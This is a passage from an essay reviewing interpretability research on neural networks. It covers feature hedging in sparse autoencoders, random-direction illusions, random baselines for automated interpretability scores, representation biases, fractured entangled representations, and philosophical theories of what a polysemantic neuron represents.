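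A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily help. In this example, the child never appears without its parent, so including some of the child doesn't make the latent active on more inputs. When two features were positively correlated but could each appear alone, a strong enough penalty removed the hedging in the researchers' tests. With negatively correlated features, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and the penalty couldn't remove it. If dogs and aeroplanes rarely appear together, for example, a dog latent might include a little "no aeroplane". Pushing the activation along the latent's direction would then suppress aeroplanes, even if the network kept the two features at right angles.

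To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 new latents to each and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had latents of their own, they should lose those parts. The researchers measured how much the old latents had changed along the directions of the new ones, compared with an identical SAE that had the same further training without the additions, and subtracted the change along random directions. The remaining change was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it didn't reach zero even with 65,536.

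Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so changing the width alone can't solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making the first few latents reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. But those first few latents are in effect a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* gives an exact condition for hedging in a simplified model. Suppose an SAE has two latents for three concepts, i, j and k. It can represent j and k separately and ignore i, or it can use one latent for i and j together and another for k. The second option has a lower error when

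pᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼₖ > pⱼ + pⱼₖ

where each p is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. In other words, merging is better if i is present in more than half of the inputs that contain j, even if the two aren't correlated.

This seems to conflict with *Feature Hedging*, where a single latent learned one of two independent features correctly. The constants probably explain the difference. In that experiment, the decoder's constant c accounted for the second feature's average value of 0.2, so the latent didn't have to. The theoretical model sets all the constants to zero, so the latents have to reconstruct the average presence of a common concept. Real SAEs usually have constants, so I expect correlation to matter more in practice than the theoretical model suggests.

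### Convincing descriptions of random directions

After an SAE has learned its directions, researchers have to work out what each latent means, usually from the texts that activate it most. This step can introduce further associations.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from before SAEs were common. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each source alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but the three descriptions have nothing in common.

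The researchers then showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether they could see a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, and some were random sentences. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
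| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. They seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. The samples are small, and the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by up to 20 percentage points either way. Even so, a clear pattern among the top examples is poor evidence that a direction has a special role in the network.

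Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along *any* direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out a different group of neighbours in each. The researchers recommend testing descriptions on several collections. Not every pattern was an illusion, since they found some directions along which the frequency of a word changed steadily in more than one collection.

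### Can the usual scores detect a random network?

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often have a language model describe them and then score the descriptions automatically. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

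To score a description, a language model read it alongside passages with some tokens marked, then judged whether the latent was really active on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For small models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

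The descriptions of the random networks' latents may well be accurate. Even an untrained network passes on which tokens are present, so an SAE can learn an easily described latent, such as one for "the" or for a full stop. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens, while latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. The scores measure whether somebody can describe a latent, not whether the network had to learn what the latent responds to.

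*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and restricts the SAE instead. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best of these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The score is the share of 100 passages for which a language model could correctly predict from a description whether the latent was active, so guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers had to identify a concept, such as a programming language, from one latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For some other tests, the paper gives results for every version:

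| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The close matches in this table come from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. An overlap of 0.8 lets a direction move up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach an overlap of 0.6 with it, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAEs could therefore have learned a lot about the network's features. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

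But they did well on the single-latent test. When 225 latents were active at a time, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Its encoder could still learn when each latent should be active, which is all this test measures. Among 73,728 latents, at least one is also likely to detect a common concept fairly well by chance.

The rate-distortion paper is even more critical of automated interpretability scores. Its theory predicts that an SAE can mix concepts less if it is allowed more active latents and larger errors. When the paper compared pairs of SAEs for Gemma, the interpretability scores moved in the opposite direction to this prediction in 89% of the pairs. I don't find this very persuasive. The theory describes the least mixing possible within given limits, and a trained SAE may mix concepts much more than that. A sparser and more accurate SAE could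 also be a better one overall.

### What happens when we know the right answer?

We can test recovery directly with artificial activations, because we know which features went into them. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each, and counted a feature as recovered if its overlap with some latent was above 0.8.

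In one version of the test, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained roughly 71% of the variation in the activations. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

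Rarity can't be the whole explanation for the missed features, although rare features are hard to learn because there are few examples of them. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200, while BatchTopK, which applies its limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each one, recovered just 3. The activations therefore contained enough information to find almost every feature, and the other SAEs failed because of how they learned. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

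Trained SAEs look better in some other tests. Board games are useful for testing because the rules determine the exact position after every move. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer trained on records of chess games. The best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board from their latents. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.01, so the best SAEs' latents must have captured something the network had learned. Still, linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of what the network represented. Heap and colleagues caution that chess differs from language, where important concepts tend to be rare.

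Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could control how GPT-2 completes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. The model has to choose the right name, and a successful edit would have the same effect as replacing an activation with one from a different sentence. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones in this test. Such a test is more informative than an interpretability score because the result depends on both the directions and how the network uses them.

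Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. That seems right to me, because the random baselines show that high scores on several popular metrics are too easy to achieve, while the chess and sentence tests show that trained SAEs can still contain real information about a network.

### Do the same latents return with another seed?

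If a latent represents one of the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different seed should find it too. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the latents in the first had an overlap of at least 0.7 with a latent in the second.

That is far more agreement than chance would produce, but the threshold allows for large differences. Suppose one SAE describes a two-dimensional space with two latents at right angles, and another uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, like the dog and aeroplane directions earlier. Each latent in the first SAE has a partner in the second with an overlap of 0.71, so they all count as matches. But each latent in the second SAE mixes the two from the first in equal parts, so a description of a latent wouldn't apply to its match.

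Something like this seems to happen in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent SAE run. According to Shi and colleagues, the stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms. But as a group, they occupied much the same subspace in every run, even though the SAEs used different axes for it.

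Stability also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. One type was very stable across runs that started from the same values, but it lost its advantage over other types when the starting values differed. Another type, trained only to preserve the network's final output, learned different latents with each seed.

An association between two concepts in one latent is much weaker evidence if the latent doesn't reappear with another seed. If only the subspace reappears, it makes more sense to describe the subspace and treat the individual latents as one of many possible ways to divide it. A latent that does reappear could still be an artefact, because the training objective rewards absorption and hedging in every run.

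### Is it the tool or the network?

None of these faults is evidence against superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that absorption occurs in the two-feature construction even though the features are at right angles, so there is no superposition for the SAE to undo and the loss alone is enough to cause absorption. The number of latents in an SAE isn't good evidence for superposition either, even when the SAE describes 2,304 dimensions with 73,728 latents. Makelov and colleagues' experiment shows that the loss can favour 1,000 latents when there are only two features.

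An SAE latent that mixes two concepts can be accurate. In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia network, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped because the network used one word as evidence for the other. A "Christmas" latent with some "December" in it would accurately describe that network.

To find out which is the case, a researcher could add latents to the SAE and continue training, as in the hedging experiment. If the "December" part moves into a new latent, the SAE had probably merged the two because it had too few latents. If it stays, the researcher could then estimate a "Christmas" direction without the SAE, by comparing passages that differ only in whether they mention Christmas, and add that direction to the network's activations. If this also makes "December" more likely, the association is in the network itself.

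## Does a network's internal structure show what it computes?

An accurate description of a network's activations can still mislead researchers about what the network does. The most prominent pattern in a layer may have little effect on the output, which may depend instead on a faint one. Two networks can also be organised quite differently inside yet give the same output for every possible input.

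### Two features learned equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several unrelated features of each input. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and a four-layer network had to report whether a particular entry was 1, which was easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which was hard. The remaining 27 entries were noise.

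The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs, and for each question the output layer only had to turn the last hidden layer's activations into a yes-or-no answer. One might therefore expect the two features to be about equally prominent in that hidden layer.

To measure prominence, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in the layer's activations one could predict from a feature's value alone. For a yes-or-no feature, this share is

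p(1 − p)‖D‖² / total variance

where p is the fraction of inputs with the feature, and D is the difference between the average activation vectors with and without it. According to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Since both features were present in about half the inputs, changing the easy one moved the average activation roughly three times as far.

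Individual neurons showed the same imbalance. Most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. The two features were independent in the data, so the mixing in neurons that respond to both comes from the network rather than the data.

### Why is the easy feature more prominent?

The order of learning is part of the reason. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and even before training, a linear probe could read it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature then became even more prominent while the network was learning the hard one, although the network's accuracy on the easy question could not improve any further.

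Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of order by training some networks on the hard question first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

A network can also compute the hard feature in more ways. A smaller version of the feature is whether exactly one of X and Y is 1. A network can compute this by testing that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by testing separately for "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" and combining the results. Both methods give the right answer but produce different intermediate activations, so the final answer alone doesn't predict all of that activity.

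To include these intermediate steps, *Representation biases* measured how much variance could be predicted from the exact pattern of the hard feature's inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard one first. The order of learning and the variety of possible methods therefore seem to explain most of the difference between the two features. The paper acknowledges that "bias" may not be the right word for all of this difference, because the two features require different computations.

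Common features were also more prominent than rare ones of equal difficulty. The researchers suggest that this is because the network learns common features earlier, but part of the difference comes from measuring prominence by variance explained. If two features move the activation equally far, the variance each explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs containing the feature. This is 0.25 for a feature present in half of inputs and 0.09 for one present in 10%, so the rarer feature explains only 36% as much variance.

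### Do other networks favour easy features?

Transformers showed related patterns. When they answered several questions in sequence about a string of letters, the features they reported earlier explained more variance at the moment of answering. On artificial English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity had more possible answers.

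However, a network can represent a harder feature more strongly than an easier one. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier to name the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. Ordinary convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across an image, represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that let information skip layers, represented shape most strongly. But when the pictures had three objects and the answers were simpler, ResNets also represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

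Training settings mattered too. In the simple networks, combining Adam, a common training method, with moderate dropout (switching off random neurons during training) eventually produced a slight preference for the hard feature. The 2025 paper's summary that the biases generally persist across training methods is fair, but these exceptions mean that nobody can assume an easy feature will be more prominent in a particular network.

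### Why variance is a poor measure of importance

In a made-up layer with two neurons, the first is 3 if the easy feature is present and −3 if it is absent. The second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard feature. If each feature is present half the time, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. But the output layer can multiply the first neuron by 1 and the second by 3, which gives 3 or −3 for either answer. Both answers then have the same confidence, and removing either neuron leaves the network unable to compute one of them.

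Suppose we add a third neuron that varies between 10 and −10 and has an outgoing weight of zero. It accounts for 91% of the variance but has no effect on the output. Variance depends only on how much an activation changes, while the activation's effect on the output also depends on what later layers do with that change.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar difference in one of their trained networks. They could reverse the network's answer about a feature for every test input, without affecting the other answer, by pushing the activations along that feature's difference vector D. The hard feature needed a smaller push, even though it was less prominent. The same is true in the invented layer, where a push of just over 1 reverses the hard answer and a push of just over 3 reverses the easy one.

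This is a problem for principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few directions to make a layer easier to study. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to answer the hard one better than chance. When they removed the top directions instead, the network's answers to the easy question suffered more than its answers to the hard one.

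Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction. In the invented layer, leaving out the easy feature adds 9 to the average squared error, compared with only 1 for the hard feature. An autoencoder trained to use few latents would therefore drop the hard feature first, even though the network needs both.

### Similar activations, different computations

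Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching up their neurons. Researchers measure how far apart each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether the two sets of distances are correlated.

The two-neuron layer supports computing the easy feature and the hard feature equally well, but inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, while inputs that differ only in the hard one are 2 apart. If all combinations are equally common, the layer's distances correlate at about 0.96 with those of a network that computes only the easy feature, and at about 0.22 with those of a network that computes only the hard one.

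The researchers found this in trained networks as well. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features could look less like each other than like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. Networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, so two of them can reach the same answers through different activations.

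Neuroscientists use the same analysis to compare artificial networks with brains. If a network and a brain both represent simple features strongly, they could appear to work alike even if they differ on everything more complicated. *Representation biases* also gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. The patterns in the encrypted data need not resemble the quantities in the calculation.

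However, differences in prominence that don't affect a network's answers can still affect what a system built on it learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were reliable predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### Can a model represent the right answer and give another?

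A feature can also be easy to read from a network that answers incorrectly, as with the number comparisons in Gemma. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five language models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Putting commas between the words corrected Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a failure to count can't fully explain their mistakes.

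Venkatesh then trained linear probes to read the count from the activations at the end of prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained more than 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer onwards, including the layers where the model settled on 8.

But these 13 prompts got longer as the count went up, so the probes may have detected the length of the list instead. Another of Venkatesh's results makes this more likely. Qwen2.5-3B, which counted ten apples correctly, still answered 10 when a banana replaced one of them. A better test would vary how many other words each list contained, so that the number of apples no longer matched the length.

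To find where the wrong answers came from, Venkatesh applied the output layer to activations from earlier layers and noted which number scored highest. In the smallest Llama, the MLP in layer 14 changed the top-scoring number from 12 to 8. Both are wrong, so this is weak evidence that the MLP replaced a correct answer. The evidence is clearer in the larger Llama, where 10 scored highest after layers 24 and 25, but the MLP in layer 26 changed the top-scoring number to 14.

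Setting the responsible MLP's output to zero changed the model's wrong answer. This is evidence that the MLP affects the answer, but it would show that the MLP was blocking a correct count only if the model then answered correctly. The study also gives no figure for how much of the activations' variance the count explained. A feature can be easy to read from the activations while explaining little of their variance, so how much variance it explains, how easily it can be read and whether it affects the output need separate tests.

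### One skull, two networks

In all these experiments, the networks had to learn several tasks or answer varied questions. A network that draws a single picture is much easier to examine, because its only inputs are pixel positions. Researchers can see its complete behaviour in one image and can also draw each neuron's activity as an image.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw almost exactly the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations. Users saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program produced variations by altering the small networks that drew them, so a skull could emerge without anyone aiming for one.

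The researchers converted this network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then took a second network with the same design but random starting weights, and trained it to copy the skull using gradient descent, the usual training method.

The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appeared in the early layers and later neurons built on them, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides didn't become symmetrical until the output layer. The copy's neurons showed irregular patches and fine patterns that looked little like a skull.

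The two networks also responded differently to changes in single weights. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense. Kumar and colleagues chose published examples that showed both networks at their best but were still broadly representative, and they released the results for every weight.

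They call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull. It is entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that ordinary training for a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, even when the outputs are excellent.

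The researchers also changed many weights at once along random directions, to check whether the copy looked disorganised only because its features didn't line up with individual neurons, like the rotated dog and aeroplane directions. This test doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, unlike the copy.

### Does the difference matter if the outputs are the same?

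*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the issue as a gap between observation and intervention, since two representations can match in everything one observes and still respond differently when somebody changes them. A simple function, y = |x|, is enough to show this. Here are three ways to compute it:

| Formula | Starting weights | Left slope after training the right side to 1.2 |
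|---|---|---|
| k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) | k = 1 | 1.2 |
| k₁ReLU(x) + k₂ReLU(−x) | k₁ = k₂ = 1 | 1 |
| aReLU(x) + bx | a = 2, b = −1 | 0.9 |

All three start with exactly the same output. Suppose we then train each one to have a slope of 1.2, using only positive values of x. The first uses one weight for both sides, so the left side becomes steeper too. The second handles the sides separately, so the left doesn't change. In the third, gradient descent raises a and b by 0.1 each, which makes the left side shallower, even though nothing in the new data supports that change.

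The first formula is best if the two sides should always match, and the second is best if they are independent. The third is wrong in either case. So we can say that entanglement is harmful here without knowing what the network will have to learn next, but we would need to know that to say whether fracture is harmful.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also helped propose the original hypothesis, tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks to change one part of a function or picture and then to restore it, and repeated this many times. Unified networks lost much less accuracy on the untouched part than networks trained from scratch.

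The variations, such as a new slope for a symmetrical function, suited the unified networks, and even these networks lost their organisation if the change was too large. A network with completely separate sides would also pass the test on |x|, because training on one side would never affect the other. So these results support the claim that entanglement causes forgetting more strongly than the claim that every regularity should have a single mechanism.

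### Is gradient descent to blame?

Picbreeder users may have favoured networks in which small changes had sensible effects, because such networks produced more interesting offspring. The copy only had to reproduce one picture, so it isn't surprising that changing its weights gave poor results. The two networks also developed in different orders. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

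Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the problem to gradient descent in general. They cite earlier work in which the evolutionary program behind Picbreeder was used to reproduce particular images without human users, and produced larger, more complicated networks than the original networks. This suggests that having a fixed target contributes to the problem.

Two later papers found that gradient descent can do better. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it finds solutions made of reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Lehman and Stanley, kept gradient descent and changed the loss:

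total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The second term comes from a small autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds the main network's activations, so the main network has to do its task with activations regular enough for the autoencoder to reproduce. With this term added, a network that drew a Picbreeder butterfly developed more regular internal patterns while producing a nearly identical picture.

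The team also trained transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round after 96. Such networks often memorise their training examples early and only much later learn to solve new ones, a pattern researchers call grokking. With weight decay alone, learning to solve new examples typically took 98,000 training steps, compared with 8,000 for the best version of the new method. Without weight decay, the typical number fell from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although in two of the eight runs with the autoencoder the network never learned to solve new examples.

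These large improvements don't all depend on the autoencoder learning what regular activations look like. In some versions, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also reduced the number of steps, to between 33,000 and 41,000, so forcing activations into fewer dimensions may be enough to produce part of the gain. In the fastest version, though, fixing the autoencoder's weights prevented seven of the eight runs from learning in time.

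### Are large language models fractured?

For large models, the original paper relies mainly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but for three chickens, two ducks and four geese it answered 10 each time instead of nine. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace particular numbers in a list but not particular words in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one.

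These examples are only suggestive. Three attempts at a prompt are too few to show much, and the tasks in each pair can differ in difficulty. For instance, replacing "I" with "You" in a sentence makes it tempting to change "am" to "are" as well, whereas a list of numbers has no grammar to correct. GPT-4 also did not make GPT-3's mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers might hide the same fractured mechanisms, as the skull image does. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so the evidence has to come from inside the models.

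The evidence so far is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which models solve arithmetic or track an Othello board with many narrow rules instead of one general method. Sheppard and colleagues, by contrast, point to the orderly shapes that language models form for days of the week, colours and counting. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in a fractured way.

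The two papers also differ on polysemantic neurons. Kumar and colleagues think superposition and polysemanticity are probably consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry. But overlap can be the best available solution when a network has too few dimensions, and the later paper explicitly does not treat polysemanticity as a sign of a bad representation.

Researchers could test this directly by teaching a model a new way of adding, using only questions about office supplies, and then asking it to add animals. If the model has one mechanism for addition, the new method should carry over. If it doesn't carry over, researchers could ablate the components that matter for adding office supplies and see whether the model can still add animals.

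## What does a neuron with unrelated triggers represent?

Ablation can show that a neuron affects how a network labels both dogs and aeroplanes, but not whether the neuron represents dogs, aeroplanes, each separately or something they share. Philosophers ask the same question about brain states, and their answers differ on whether an accidental association is part of what a network represents.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the written sentence "roses are red", which consists of ink marks but is about flowers and their colour. Two people can write that sentence in very different handwriting, so different vehicles can have the same content. In a neural network, the vehicle could be one neuron's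 activation, a direction in activation space or the pattern of activations across a whole layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts activate it strongly and changing its activity affects behaviour related to both. This definition leaves open whether the neuron represents two things.

### A sniffer dog at an airport

An invented layer makes the question more precise. As in the arrangement suggested in *Incidental polysemanticity*, dogs and aeroplanes share a neuron, and the network uses a park neuron and an airport neuron to choose between the two answers:

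| Picture | Shared | Park | Airport | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a park | 1 | 1 | 0 | "dog" |
| Aeroplane at an airport | 1 | 0 | 1 | "aeroplane" |
| Empty park | 0 | 1 | 0 | neither |
| Empty runway | 0 | 0 | 1 | neither |
| Sniffer dog at an airport, no aeroplane in view | 1 | 0 | 1 | "aeroplane" |

The network gets the last picture wrong. If the shared neuron's activity means "dog or aeroplane", it represents the picture correctly and the mistake happens later. If it means "aeroplane" in this setting, it already misrepresents the picture. A theory of content should let us determine which meaning the activity has.

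### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. But a fox in poor light can cause the same state as a dog. We would like to call this a mistake, yet on the causal theory the state might just mean "dog or fox", in which case it is correct. One can always add another cause to the "or" list, and if every cause goes on it, the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984.

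"Dog or aeroplane" is a fair description of the information in the shared neuron's activation, because somebody who sees only that it is 1 can't tell which of the two is in the picture. Such descriptions seem contrived in most examples in the literature, such as "dog or fox", but this case is the best argument for basing content on information. That approach also fits the way researchers use probes, a connection that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also makes. On this view, the neuron's activation is correct for the picture of the sniffer dog, and the error occurs in the output layer, which misclassifies the picture because of the airport.

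Judging what a neuron represents by the information it carries always favours longer lists. Suppose that when the neuron is active, the picture shows a dog 60% of the time, an aeroplane 38% of the time and a horse 2% of the time. "Dog or aeroplane" is then correct 98% of the time, but "dog, aeroplane or horse" is always correct, so the horse no longer counts as a mistake. Choosing the single strongest correlation doesn't help either. Shea points out that an animal may rely on a weak sign of a predator because missing a predator would be fatal.

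One could say that a neuron represents only what activates it under normal conditions. This would exclude a fox in fog, but not aeroplanes, which activate the shared neuron even in perfect light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the further objection that the content could then be "dog under normal conditions" instead of "dog".

Fodor's own solution relies on what he called asymmetric dependence. Foxes activate the dog state only because dogs do, so breaking the link with dogs would also break the link with foxes, but not the other way round. The content is therefore "dog". But neither of the shared neuron's links depends on the other. Removing the incoming weights that make it respond to aeroplanes would not stop it responding to dogs, and vice versa. Fodor's test can rule out foxes, but it gives no reason to prefer dogs to aeroplanes.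 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that determine content from the rest.

### What is the neuron for?

Ruth Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which bases a state's content on its function. When a honeybee returns to the hive, its dance tells other bees where to fly. Two seconds of waggling straight up might send them 400 metres towards the sun. Such flights helped earlier colonies survive because there was nectar where the bees were sent, so the content of the dance is "nectar 400 metres towards the sun". If there is no nectar there, the dance is wrong, whatever caused it.

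Training can give a network's states functions in a similar way, by keeping the weights that lead to correct answers. In the invented layer, when the shared and airport neurons were both active during training, the output "aeroplane" was correct because there was an aeroplane. The two activations together therefore mean "aeroplane", and they misrepresent the sniffer dog as an aeroplane.

It is harder to say what the shared neuron means on its own. Two outputs use it, much as two audiences use an animal signal that Shea describes. When a chicken sees a predator, it makes a call that warns other chickens and lets the predator know it has lost the advantage of surprise. The call has two contents because its audiences use different information. Similarly, the shared neuron could mean "dog" for one output and "aeroplane" for the other, without ever meaning "dog or aeroplane".

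Fodor thought that appealing to functions did not help with the disjunction problem. Training kept the shared neuron because it was useful for both dogs and aeroplanes, so its function could just as well be to detect "dog or aeroplane". Shapiro (1992) replied that the problem is inevitable only if one assumes, as Fodor did, that a state's content must be its cause. Millikan's theory instead bases content on the conditions under which the response succeeds.

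On Shea's own theory, what a state represents depends on which correlations best explain, step by step, how a system achieves what learning or evolution has shaped it to do. The theory doesn't require a separate user for each state. A rough test is to imagine making a correlation more reliable and ask how much the system would improve. If the shared neuron became a perfect dog detector, the network would miss every aeroplane, but the network would improve if the neuron became better at detecting either dogs or aeroplanes, for example by no longer responding to horses.

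This seems to favour "dog or aeroplane". But the test covers only natural properties, because Shea thinks arbitrary "or" lists make poor explanations. So the neuron has no obvious content, even though the network's method does use the disjunction. Shea accepts that content can be somewhat indeterminate, but the alternatives in his examples are much more closely related than dogs and aeroplanes. One example is whether a state in a monkey's brain means "most of the dots are red" or "the moving surface is mostly red".

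Whether a disjunction is arbitrary also depends on the task. For example, a device that records birdsong might have to discard recordings spoiled by other sounds. If one of its neurons were active for barking and aircraft noise, these triggers would look unrelated, but both would be reasons to discard a recording. The neuron would represent a single, sensible content, "noise that spoils a recording", and there would be no reason to call the association an artefact.

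### Can similarities determine content?

Two networks can learn the same categories with different numbers of neurons, so a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and a longer paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell suggested comparing the distances between activations within each network instead, much as representational similarity analysis does. They found similar patterns of distances in networks trained on the same categorisation task, even when the networks had different numbers of hidden neurons and their inputs were encoded differently.

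This approach is attractive because a state gets its content from its place among the other states, rather than from how the network happens to divide its work among neurons. In the invented layer, a dog in a park and an aeroplane at an airport are 1.41 apart, although they share a neuron. The sniffer dog is at a distance of 0 from the aeroplane and 1.41 from the other dog, so the layer represents it as an aeroplane. The dog in the park is closer to the empty park, at a distance of 1, than to the sniffer dog, so on this account the layer hardly represents dogs as a kind.

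But distances alone don't determine which state is about dogs. For the first four pictures in the table, we can swap dogs with aeroplanes and parks with airports, and every distance stays the same. Laakso and Cottrell's comparison avoids this confusion by giving both networks the same inputs and matching the results input by input. It therefore relies partly on the link between inputs and activations, and that link caused the disjunction problem.

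Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related objection to the claim that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. They argue that similar distances between states show that two models organise information alike, but not what any state represents. They add that some of the similarity may be accidental, citing Gröger and colleagues' finding that bigger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some local ones remained.

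### How do later layers use it?

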